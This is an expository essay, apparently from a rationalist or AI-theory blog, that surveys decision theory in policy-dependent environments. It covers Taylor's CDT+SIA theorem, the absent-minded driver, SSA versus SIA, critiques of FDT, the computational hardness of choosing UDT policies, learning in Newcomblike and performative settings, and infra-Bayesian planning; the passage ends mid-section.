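Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves that, in a large class of problems, a causal decision theorist never has to reject UDT's policies, even though it judges one act at a time, after updating on what it has observed.

A memoryless Cartesian environment consists of

- a set of states, with an initial state and some terminal states;
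- a set of actions and a set of observations;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action;
- an observation function, which determines what the agent observes in each state;
- a utility for each terminal state.

At every step the agent receives an observation and acts, until the run reaches a terminal state. The agent has no memory, so its policy π sets the probability π(a | o) of each action a based only on the current observation o. Taylor assumes the expected number of steps is finite from any state under any policy.

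Such an environment is a policy-parametrised world, since choosing π fixes the expected utility of a run. It can represent Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging if the predictor runs a copy of the agent, because the copy's decision and the real agent's decision are then separate steps at which the agent receives the same observation. The modeller has to find the copy inside the predictor and label it as the agent.

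The theorem uses three quantities. Let V(s) be the expected utility of being in state s and following π from there. Let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Let F(s) be the expected number of times a run under π visits s.

The agent may not know which state it is in, because several can produce the same observation. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), it weights each possible situation by the expected number of times that it, or a copy of it, would be in that situation. When the agent observes o, the weight of state s is therefore F(s) if s produces o, and zero otherwise. Taylor leaves these weights unnormalised so that they are also defined for an observation that never occurs. Dividing by their sum gives ordinary probabilities.

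A policy is locally optimal if, for every observation o, each action a that it takes with positive probability maximises

Σ F(s) × Q(s, a),

summed over the states s that produce o. This is causal decision theory with SIA. The agent considers changing its action here and now, and holds fixed both its beliefs about where it is and what it will do at every other step.

The theorem says that every globally optimal policy is locally optimal. To prove it, take any policy and move a small probability ε from action a to action b on observation o. Each time the run reaches a state s that produces o, the agent now takes b in place of a with probability ε, which changes the expected utility from there by ε × [Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)]. The run reaches s F(s) times on average, so the total change is

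ε × Σ F(s) × [Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)],

plus terms in ε² and higher powers, which come from runs where the change matters more than once. These are negligible when ε is small. Now suppose the policy isn't locally optimal. Then it takes some action a with positive probability although some b has a larger sum. The expression above is positive, the shift raises expected utility, and the policy wasn't globally optimal either.

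In Newcomb's problem, a simulated agent chooses first and the real agent chooses later, and neither can tell which it is. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 more than two-boxing for the simulated agent, because it fills the real agent's box, and $1,000 less for the real agent. Each choice occurs once per run, so one-boxing is worth $999,000 more when the two are added, whatever the policy. Always one-boxing is therefore the only locally optimal policy. Cooper and colleagues use this argument to let a causal decision theorist take one box, and Taylor's theorem shows that it applies well beyond Newcomb's problem.

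The analysis depends on the predictor containing something the agent could mistake for itself. Taylor says it's unclear how to extend the analysis to cases such as an agent that simulates its predictor.

### The absent-minded driver

The classic test for this kind of reasoning is the absent-minded driver problem, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver's route has two intersections that look alike, and at each one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Exiting at the first is worth 0, exiting at the second is worth 4, and never exiting is worth 1.

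He gets the same observation at both intersections, so his policy is a single number, the probability p of continuing. Its expected utility is

W(p) = (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. The maximum is at p = 2/3, where the driver expects 4/3.

Does he still agree with this policy when he reaches an intersection? He is certain to visit the first and visits the second with probability 2/3. SIA therefore gives the two intersections weights in the ratio 1 to 2/3, or probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5. Exiting is worth

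3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.

If he continues from the first intersection, he reaches the second and follows his policy there, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Continuing is therefore worth

3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The two actions are equally good, so he has no objection to choosing between them at random with the planned probabilities. Piccione and Rubinstein's paper already contained this case of the theorem, as a commenter on Taylor's post points out.

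The agreement depends on what the driver thinks he is deciding. Battigalli (1997) reports Piccione and Rubinstein's point that with imperfect recall a plan that was optimal at the start need not be time consistent, even though the driver's preferences never change. Suppose that at the intersection he keeps the probabilities 3/5 and 2/5 but reconsiders his whole policy, assuming that he will follow the new p both now and later. He then maximises

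3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

which is largest at p = 1/3, so he wants to abandon the plan. If he repeats the exercise until his beliefs and his policy match, he settles on p = 4/9, with an expected utility of only 32/27 at the outset, against 4/3 for the original plan. He has counted his influence over the second intersection twice: in the extra weight SIA gives to runs that reach it, and again in supposing that his present choice fixes what he does at both.

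The driver's best policy is random, which is unusual. McGregor, timorl and Virgo explain why in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). Their agents act step by step in an environment where a success may occur at any step, and a policy is optimal if it maximises the probability of at least one success. If the agent may use any policy, including ones that depend on its whole history, a policy is uniquely optimal for some environment exactly when it is deterministic.

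One half of the proof shows that a random policy can't be uniquely best. Such a policy is a mixture of other policies, and its probability of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well. The other half shows that every deterministic policy is uniquely best in some environment. In that environment, the agent has a 3/4 chance of success at each step as long as it does what the policy would do, and no chance at any step after its first departure. Only that policy is therefore certain to succeed eventually.

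The first half of the proof doesn't apply to the driver because he has no memory. To mix "always exit" and "always continue", he would have to toss a coin once and remember the result, but he tosses afresh at each intersection. McGregor and colleagues use a version of his problem to show that a random policy can be uniquely optimal among memoryless ones. A random policy can also be uniquely optimal for an agent with a perfect memory if the world depends directly on the policy's probabilities, as in Death in Damascus, because the reward for a random policy there isn't an average of the rewards for the two deterministic policies.

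### Locally optimal and far from best

Taylor's condition is necessary for a policy to be the best, but not sufficient. Suppose two copies of an agent are in separate rooms, each with two buttons. They win $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing otherwise. If their policy is to press button 1, each copy reasons that the other will press 1, so pressing 1 wins $100 and pressing 2 wins nothing. The policy is therefore locally optimal, even though it wins only half the available prize.

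A worse policy also satisfies the condition. If each copy presses button 2 with probability q, their expected payoff in dollars is 100(1 − q)² + 200q². At q = 1/3, pressing either button is worth the same (100 × 2/3 = 200 × 1/3), so the condition holds. But the expected payoff is then about $67, the lowest for any q.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that the policies that pass are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the utility maximisation, meaning those that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum under constraints. At such a point, moving a little probability between actions brings no first-order gain. The best policy is always such a point, but a poor local maximum can be one too, as can a minimum, which is what happens with the buttons.

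Dai gave a driver's version of the problem in a comment on Demski's *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019). Exiting at the first intersection is worth 1, exiting at the second is worth 0, and never exiting is worth 2, so the driver should continue at both. But if his policy is always to exit, he is sure he is at the first intersection, and he expects that if he continued he would exit at the second and get 0. So he exits. Dai called this "obviously crazy" and pointed out that UDT1 avoids the problem. UDT1 evaluates what would follow if its code returned "continue" on this input, and the code returns the same thing at both intersections.

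So a causal reasoner with SIA can endorse the best policy once it has adopted it, but may endorse a bad policy just as firmly. Choosing the policy that maximises W avoids this problem.

### Evidential theory and the self-sampling assumption

Evidential decision theory treats an action as evidence about what the agent's copies do, so it shouldn't get stuck in the same way. In a comment on Taylor's post, Caspar Oesterheld showed that it too agrees with every ex ante optimal policy if it uses a different rule for self-location, the self-sampling assumption (SSA). In the form he uses, SSA first assigns a probability to each complete history that contains the current observation, then divides that probability equally among the points in the history where the agent has the observation.

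In the absent-minded driver problem, the history in which the driver exits at the second intersection has probability p(1 − p). It contains two intersections, so SSA gives each of them half of that probability. Evidential decision theory assumes that he continues with probability p at both, and it assigns the utility of 4 to both halves. Together they contribute 4p(1 − p), the same as the undivided history. Adding up all the histories gives 4p − 3p², which is the expected utility before the journey.

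In general, evidential theory counts the choice once for each copy, which cancels the division by the number of copies. The probability of receiving the observation also drops out, because in these environments it can't depend on how the agent would respond to it. This leaves the ex ante expected utility of changing the policy's response to that one observation. In the two-button game, the agent compares $100 with $200 and presses button 2.

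It matters which self-location rule a decision theory is paired with. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows this with a bet for Sleeping Beauty. She wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier awakening. Each time she wakes, she chooses Left, which pays 5 if the coin landed heads, or Right, which pays 2 per awakening if it landed tails. The probability of heads is 1/3 under SIA and 1/2 under SSA.

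| How Beauty evaluates the bet | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | ½ × 5 = 5/2 | ½ × 2 × 2 = 2 |
| Causal theory with SIA | ⅓ × 5 = 5/3 | ⅔ × 2 = 4/3 |
| Evidential theory with SSA | ½ × 5 = 5/2 | ½ × 2 × 2 = 2 |
| Evidential theory with SIA | ⅓ × 5 = 5/3 | ⅔ × 2 × 2 = 8/3 |

Evidential theory with SIA counts the second awakening twice and so chooses Right, which is wrong by the ex ante standard. Causal theory with SSA never counts the second awakening. It still chooses correctly here, but if Left paid 3, it would choose Left even though Right would be the better policy in advance, with an expected payoff of 2 rather than 3/2.

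Oesterheld's result allows a policy to be poor as a whole when there are several observations, because each response can still be best given the others. The result also assumes that the agent's choice is evidence only about copies with the same observation. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds. Beauty wakes once to a red light in the first, once to a green light in the second, and twice in the third, once to each. Left pays 3 in each of the first two worlds, and Right pays 2 per awakening in the third. In advance, always choosing Left is worth ⅔ × 3 = 2 and always choosing Right is worth ⅓ × 2 × 2 = 4/3. But on seeing red, Beauty gives the first and third worlds probability ½ each. If she reasons that by symmetry she would choose the same on green, Right is worth ½ × 4 = 2 and Left only 3/2, so she chooses Right. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* uses a case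 with these payoffs to argue against evidential reasoners who adopt SSA.

Demski had written that causal theory with SIA, evidential theory with SSA, and UDT1 were all equivalent. He withdrew this after Dai ranked them by how well they coordinate. Copies of an agent using causal theory with SIA can fail to coordinate even when they have the same observation. With evidential theory and SSA, they coordinate in that case but not when their observations differ. With UDT1, they can sometimes coordinate in both cases, and where they can't, the agent needs to choose its whole policy at once.

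### The best policy and the rational act

All these gains presuppose that the ex ante optimal policy is the right thing to aim for. Schwarz denies that this policy settles what to do. He accepts that in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, one-boxers tend to leave with more money. But once you can see the million, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more, and he thinks that is the rational act.

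In Schwarz's blackmail example, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you will never be in a similar situation again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane because you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail isn't one of your options. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

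Schwarz also disputes the claim that agents like this do better. If two agents both face the threat, the one who pays is far better off. The one who refuses does better only if the comparison includes how often each gets threatened. Schwarz allows that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should consider this, but the engineer could also change what the agent wants. A causal decision theorist with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay, and a blackmailer who knew this would not threaten it. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

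One of Schwarz's cases seems to count against FDT even over a lifetime. Having a child would make you miserable, but your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT you should have the child. Maximising W gives the same answer if the father's decision is treated as another lookup in π, and everyone who follows it is miserable. A reader replied that the policy still does what it should, because it makes non-existence less likely. This seems right if people who never existed count in the comparison. Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

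The same reader argued that with perfect predictors, the situations in which a causal decision theorist does better can't occur, and that with imperfect ones they are rare. Schwarz answered that he had imperfect predictors in mind. He agrees that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he thinks a better test is which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how the agent got into them. By that test, causal decision theory generally wins. The two sides use different measures of success, and W doesn't determine which one measures rationality.

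Another reply denies that you know you are "already there", because you may be the predictor's simulation. *CDT=EDT=UDT* treats this as the natural way to handle transparent boxes, and a memoryless Cartesian environment does it automatically. Schwarz objects that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. His confidence looks misplaced if the predictor runs a perfect copy of him, because the copy would be just as sure. But his objection holds when a blackmailer is simply a good judge of character, since there is then no copy that he could be.

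A more conciliatory proposal is to drop the word "rational" and call the subject a theory of commitment. Everyone agrees that before the blackmailer chooses a victim, you should commit to refusing, if you can. You could also make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. You would then act as UDT or FDT recommends, and causal decision theory could keep its account of what is rational in the moment. On this view, maximising W is a way to work out what the general commitment requires.

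This makes some recommendations easier to understand but no easier to carry out. Suppose you must take one of two boxes. You can see a live bomb in the left one, and taking the right one means several hours of cleaning. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases placed the bomb because it expected you to take the right box if you saw a bomb in the left. If you would accept a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death to avoid the cleaning, the best policy is to take the left box even when you see the bomb. A commitment theorist can say that you were extraordinarily unlucky and are keeping your word, whereas Schwarz would say that you should take the right box.

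A causal decision theorist who makes the general commitment today has a reason to apply it only to predictions that the commitment can influence. If the predictor examined you last year, committing now to one-box cannot affect whether the box is full, so a causal decision theorist would leave that case out. UDT includes it, because the prediction depends on the policy regardless of when the predictor made it.

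## The cost of computing and learning the best policy

Choosing the policy that maximises W is an ordinary optimisation problem, but the number of policies grows so fast that an agent can compare them all only in very small worlds.

### Counting policies

Suppose an agent has two possible observations and two possible actions, in a world that lasts n steps. Its policy specifies an action for every history of fewer than n observations. With n = 3, there is one empty history, two histories with one observation and four with two. That makes 7 decision points and 2^7 = 128 deterministic policies.

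| Steps | Decision points | Deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2^1023, or about 9 × 10^307 |

The number of policies grows doubly exponentially with n, because it is exponential in the number of decision points, which is exponential in n.

An ordinary environment allows just as many policies, but the agent doesn't have to compare them. It can find the best final action for each possible record of observations and actions, then work backwards to the first decision. With ten steps, this takes 349,525 comparisons between two actions. Working backwards fails when the world depends on the policy, because an action may have benefits in a branch the agent isn't in. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that worked backwards from the decision after heads would refuse to pay.

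The environment is also very large. A policy-selection environment, the step-by-step form of W, specifies the probability of the next observation for every combination of history and policy. With only deterministic policies, that takes 7 × 128 = 896 numbers for three steps and 1,023 × 2^1023 for ten. Appel points out that UDT1.1 therefore uses an enormous amount of data about its environment. The problem description includes all of this data from the start, with no explanation of where it came from.

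Without further assumptions, an agent that can only test policies one by one may have to test nearly all of them to find the best one. This is because, for any policy, some environment gives a good outcome to that policy and a terrible one to all the others.

### Small problems can be hard too

Most decision problems that people discuss have short descriptions, but an agent can't always reason about the description instead of enumerating policies, assuming that standard conjectures about computation are true. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* shows this for problems like the absent-minded driver's, in which a player can't distinguish some situations from others. The expected utility in such a game is a polynomial in the policy's probabilities, such as the driver's 4p − 3p². Conversely, every polynomial is the expected utility of some game of this kind,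 so finding the best policy is as hard as maximising a polynomial over probabilities.

That problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems that have had no known fast method for decades. It remains NP-hard even when the game is at most three moves deep and every decision looks the same to the player. Even getting close to the best score is hard in these games. Some games are hard even though the player never meets the same situation twice in one run. But a player with perfect memory can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the game.

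These results are about the worst case, so many particular games may still be easy to solve. But they rule out a fast method that works for every game, even for an agent that has a complete description of the problem.

### Locally affine environments

Appel's response is to restrict the environments. Call the two actions 0 and 1, and let π(h') be the probability that the agent takes action 1 after history h'. In a locally affine environment, the probability that the next observation after h is a 1 has the form

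P(1 after h) = c_h + Σ m_h(h') × π(h'),

summed over every history h' at which the agent acts. "Affine" means linear apart from the constant c_h. Raising π(h') by 0.1 changes the probability by 0.1 × m_h(h'), regardless of what the policy does elsewhere. The effects of different decisions on a given observation simply add up.

Each history now needs one constant and one coefficient per decision point. With three steps, that makes 7 × 8 = 56 numbers, compared with 896 before. With ten steps, it makes 1,023 × 1,024, or about a million. The total still grows exponentially with n, but no longer doubly exponentially.

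The restriction is less limiting than it seems, because a locally affine environment can approximate one that varies smoothly with the policy. The agent can start from some default policy and replace the environment with its tangent there, as one approximates a curve by a straight line. The tangent is accurate for policies close to the default, but further away it may give "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. Appel calls an environment strongly locally affine if it is affine and always gives valid probabilities.

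The coefficient m_h(h') measures how much the agent's behaviour after h' affects what it observes after h. Its absolute value is the influence of h' on h, and the influences of all the histories on h make up the influence measure of h. In counterfactual mugging, if action 1 is handing over the money, Omega pays after tails with probability π("heads"). The influence of "heads" on what follows tails is therefore 1, and no other decision influences it. If Omega predicted poorly, paying 52% of agents who would hand over the money and 49% of those who wouldn't, the influence would be 0.03.

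### How long early commitments last

An agent that commits to a policy at the start does so when it knows least, so it may choose a foolish one. Appel uses influence measures to ask whether the agent would ever abandon such a policy.

Suppose the agent has reached a history h' to which it initially gave probability μ(h'), and its utilities lie between 0 and 1. Through what happens from now on, its action can change the initial expected utility by at most μ(h'). Through the very first observation, which may have depended on a prediction of this action, it can change expected utility by at most m(h'), the influence of h' on that observation. As a rough guide, ordinary consequences decide the matter if μ(h') is larger, and the effect on the start of time decides it if m(h') is larger. (A full comparison would add up the influences on all the other observations too, weighted by their probabilities.)

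The probability μ(h') shrinks quickly as the history gets longer. If the observations are like fair coin tosses, any particular run of seven has probability 1/128, which is less than 0.01. An agent that believed all its choices had an influence of 0.01 on the first observation would therefore be bound by its original plan from the seventh observation on, however much it learned.

In a strongly locally affine environment this can't happen. The probability of the first observation is highest when the agent takes action 1 wherever the coefficient is positive and action 0 elsewhere, and lowest when it does the opposite. The difference between these two probabilities is the sum of all the influences, so that sum is at most 1. So at most 100 histories can have an influence of 0.01, but there are 128 histories of length seven alone.

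By the same bound, the agent defers to its earliest self at most once in expectation. The expected number of times is the sum of μ(h') over the histories where m(h') is larger than μ(h'). This is smaller than the sum of m(h') over those histories, which is at most 1.

Some environments demand complete obedience. In a three-step example, the first observation is good with probability equal to the chance that the agent would comply at all 7 decision points. Near the fully compliant policy, each decision has an influence of 1, for a total of 7. The tangent there assigns an agent that never complies a "probability" of 1 − 7 = −6, so this environment is not strongly locally affine. An agent that takes it seriously can keep obeying forever, because even when everything it sees contradicts the environment, it may still think that disobeying now would have made the first observation worse.

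The limit of one deferral holds only on average, so the agent might keep deferring indefinitely along a history that it initially thought very improbable. Appel therefore suggests the stricter requirement that the average ratio of influence to probability tend to zero along every infinite history. The agent would then defer to any given early self in a vanishing fraction of its decisions.

All of this assumes that the agent's earlier and later selves agree about the influences, but an agent that has to work them out will change its mind as it thinks. Appel discusses this problem in *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*. He favours leaving decisions to the later self by default, because it can respond to things the earlier self didn't plan for. The exceptions are when an opponent can see a commitment made today but can't foresee tomorrow's decision, and when the later self's estimates are predictably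 bad. In his scheme, the agent judges effects on its future by its current beliefs, and effects on an earlier event by the beliefs it held just before that event, when it could still have made a commitment.

The follow-up reduces the computation further by having each earlier self track only the effect of later actions on its expected utility, not how they produce that effect. At ten steps, this takes a few thousand numbers, down from a million. Grouping similar situations could make the amount of computation polynomial in n, but Appel says he doesn't know a principled way to group them.

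### The Surprise Game

A locally affine environment is shorter to write down, but finding the best policy for it may still be hard. Appel's Surprise Game is a small example. The agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. Fighting gives a reward of 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with probability p, which is also the probability that the agent fights.

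Both probabilities are affine in p. The agent fights with probability p, and if it does, it finds the monster unprepared with probability 1 − p. But winning requires both, so the expected utility multiplies them:

(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × (1 − p) × 1 = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

This is largest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16. Never fighting earns 1/2 and always fighting earns 0, so the agent does best by randomising.

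In longer problems too, the expected utility can be a polynomial of high degree even if every factor is affine, because the probability of a complete history is a product with one factor per step. The hard games with imperfect recall can be rewritten as strongly locally affine environments, since the probability of each branch at each point is either fixed or equal to one of the policy's own probabilities. Finding the best policy is therefore still NP-hard under Appel's restriction.

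Appel settles for improving the policy in small steps. In the Surprise Game, the slope of expected utility is 0.5 − 2p, where p is the probability of fighting. An agent should therefore fight slightly more often if it believes it fights less than a quarter of the time, and less often if it believes it fights more than that. Appel also suggests an even cruder rule, in which the agent calculates the slope once, then fights if it is positive and doesn't if it is negative. If the agent keeps accurate beliefs about its own behaviour, those beliefs should stay close to 1/4, and it should end up fighting about a quarter of the time without randomising.

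This works only if the monster can't predict the agent better than the agent predicts itself. A monster that could run the agent's calculation would be prepared for every fight, so the agent would average 3/4 × 0.5 = 0.375, which is worse than never fighting. Climbing can also stop at a poor local optimum, as with the two copies that both press button 1. Appel hopes this will be rare when there are very many directions to improve in, as experience with training neural networks suggests, but he has no proof.

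### Learning the value of actions

An agent that doesn't know W has to learn about it from experience. Bell and colleagues study how standard learning algorithms do this in what they call a Newcomblike decision process, which modifies a Markov decision process by letting the transition function T(s, a, π) and reward function R(s, a, s', π) depend on the policy π. Here s is the state, a is the action and s' is the next state.

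A value-based learner estimates q_π(a | s), the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less, for taking action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. It revises these estimates as rewards come in, and increasingly takes whichever action has the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability in a state has the highest q_π in that state. The term comes from philosophy, where a decision is ratifiable if the chosen act still looks best assuming you have decided on it.

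Their main theorem assumes that the learner's probability of taking an action with nearly the highest estimated value tends to one, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If the policy does converge, the limit must be ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. Otherwise, the limiting policy would neglect a better action in one of those states, the estimates would eventually reflect this, and the learner would move away from the policy.

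In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, for any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take both. A learner that meets the theorem's conditions and converges therefore ends up with the worst available policy. It earns 5 per round, whereas always taking one box would earn 10.

Occasionally trying one-boxing doesn't help the learner, because the predictor responds to its policy, which a rare experiment barely changes. The box is almost always empty, so the learner concludes that one-boxing is bad. In effect, it has learned `W_causal(pi, act)` with `pi` fixed at its current policy, but the best policy depends on `W(pi)`.

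A learner that stops experimenting may avoid this trap. The policy it converges to only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Any deterministic policy meets this condition, including always one-boxing, so a learner that happened to settle on one-boxing early could keep doing it.

Some learners never settle on a policy. A ratifiable policy always exists if T and R vary continuously with the policy, but the learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A common type of learner almost always takes the action it estimates to be best and occasionally picks another at random, so it can't keep choosing each city half the time. Another type, the softmax learner, gives each action a probability that rises with its estimated value, so it can settle on a mixture. Bell and colleagues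 tested it on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo still pays 5. If it reduced its randomness slowly enough, it reliably learned to flee with probability 2/3, which is the best policy. But they also built a problem with three actions in which a softmax learner almost surely never converges.

They expect most real environments to be only partly Newcomblike. A self-driving car's surroundings respond mostly to what it does on the road, and only in some respects to what others know about its driving style. For such cases, they suggest extending existing learners to detect and correct these failures.

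### Learning the value of policies

An alternative is to assign values to whole policies. A learner that one-boxes for a long stretch and then two-boxes for another will find that one-boxing yields 10 and two-boxing yields 5. This works when there are only a few policies to try.

Research on performative reinforcement learning, where deploying a policy changes the environment, makes the same distinction in different terms. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a performatively optimal policy as one that earns the most in the environment it brings about. Such a policy maximises W. A performatively stable policy is one that no other policy could beat if the environment stayed as the stable policy made it. In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing is performatively optimal and always two-boxing is performatively stable.

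Most algorithms in this field look for stable policies by repeatedly retraining, each time treating the current environment as fixed. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that aims for the optimal policy instead. It deploys slightly different policies, compares their total rewards to estimate which direction of change increases W, and moves the policy in that direction. They prove that it gets close to an optimal policy in polynomial time, which they say is the first such result.

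The proof requires the environment to change smoothly with the policy and the agent to visit every state often enough. It also adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, and the bonus must be large compared with the environment's sensitivity to the policy. This bonus changes which policy is best. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, a bonus of 5 times the policy's entropy (a standard measure of randomness) would lower the best probability of one-boxing from 1 to about 0.73. The guarantee is therefore most useful when the world depends only weakly on the policy.

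Without such assumptions, even stability is not always achievable. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, lets the learner draw a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode, and lets the environment respond to the policy in any way, including with sudden jumps. A simple algorithm then always approaches local stability, where no small change of policy looks worthwhile in the environments the mixture produces. But in one of Mandal's examples, whichever mixture the learner uses, some larger change looks clearly worthwhile.

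Neither kind of stability would lead a learner to one-box. In both definitions, the learner compares its policy with alternatives while holding the environment's response fixed, so an agent that always one-boxes calculates that it would gain 5 by switching to two-boxing.

### Planning for the worst case

Another approach, infra-Bayesianism, does not require a complete description of the world. In this framework, associated with the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, with no weights for how likely each one is. The agent scores each policy by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set and picks the policy with the highest score. Since the worst distribution can differ between policies, a set of ordinary environments can sometimes represent a single environment that responds to the policy.

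Worst-case reasoning needs an unusual way of updating. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets to act, and two environments are possible:

| Environment | Tails | Heads, safe action | Heads, risky action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Before the toss, planning to play safe is worth 7 in the first environment and 2 in the second, so it guarantees 2. Planning to take the risk is worth 5 and 3, so it guarantees 3 and is the better plan. If the coin then lands heads, an agent that no longer considers tails sees a guaranteed 4 from the safe action and a guaranteed 0 from the risky one, so it abandons its plan and plays safe.

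The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping track, for each environment, of the probability of having reached this point and the expected utility from the branches that didn't happen. These are 1/2 and 5 for the first environment, and 1/2 and 0 for the second. Including them in the calculation gives the original guarantees of 2 and 3, so the agent sticks to its plan. As *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* points out, the agent needs to know how its policy behaves in the branches it missed, but not what it will do from here on.

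*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* implements this in a program for problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes. Each hypothesis is a finite list of probability distributions, each stored with the two extra numbers, a scale and an offset. The program keeps only the distributions that could be the worst for some policy. When the list has only one member, the program behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent.

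In its version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + (1 − α). The expected reward is ten times this probability, plus 1 − p for the transparent box. It rises with p when 10(2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55. The program correctly one-boxed above that threshold and two-boxed below it. But it had the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the result confirms that it can maximise W when it is given W and doesn't have to learn it.

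The paper's test of learning has no predictor, and the agent chooses repeatedly between two arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other does so with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to whether the world is risky, and plans for the worse case. The Bayesian agents start with a definite probability that it is risky. One type always takes the action with the highest expected reward. The other uses Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than one that knows the true world.

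| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Initial probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

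The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent whose initial probability is badly wrong, but no better than a greedy one whose initial probability is right. In mostly safe worlds, its caution loses a lot of reward. The arms differ by 0.4 per pull there, and its median regret equals the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times. Its regret also keeps growing in proportion to time. The program handles only small sets of hypotheses and one-step decisions.

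In theory, an agent can learn better than this. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) study learners whose hypotheses are sets of distributions and which can choose a whole policy to follow for each episode. Regret is the gap between the learner's reward and the best reward it could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis. For environments with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, they prove that a learner can keep its regret after T episodes to roughly H√(S³AT). The average regret per episode therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of policies. The agent would need few episodes, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient and would require an impractical amount of calculation between them.

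Kosoy and Pathak (2026) find a case where the calculation is also fast in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. The learner's options and the possible outcomes each form a ball (in one dimension, an interval), and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations, possibly with constant terms, that relate the chosen option to the average outcome. A polynomial-time learner then achieves regret of roughly √T, but several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard. Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem fits this case if the learner directly chooses its probability q of one-boxing, because the average reward is 5 + 5q. The Surprise Game doesn't fit because its expected utility contains a −p² term, which is not linear.

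## Worlds that respond to the agent's code and not only to its behaviour

Even when W exists, finding the policy that maximises it can be slow or infeasible. But for some worlds no W exists, because two agents that would do exactly the same thing in every situation can still get different outcomes.

Let V(S) be the outcome when program S is the agent, and let π_S be the policy that S computes. Given a constant world program, we can compute V(S) by putting S in the agent's place and running the result. To replace V with a function of the policy, we need a W such that V(S) = W(π_S) for every S.

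### The exact condition

Such a W exists if and only if any two programs with the same policy get the same outcome. The proof takes two lines:

- If W exists and π_S = π_T, then V(S) = W(π_S) = W(π_T) = V(T).
- If programs with the same policy always get the same outcome, let W(π) be V(S) for any S that computes π. It makes no difference which S we pick.

A world that meets this condition depends on the agent extensionally. In logic, the extension of a function is its list of inputs and outputs, as opposed to the rule for computing them. If the world involves chance, V(S) is a probability distribution over outcomes and the proof is unchanged.

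A predictor may read the agent's code S line by line and still depend on it only extensionally, provided that its forecast depends only on what S would do.

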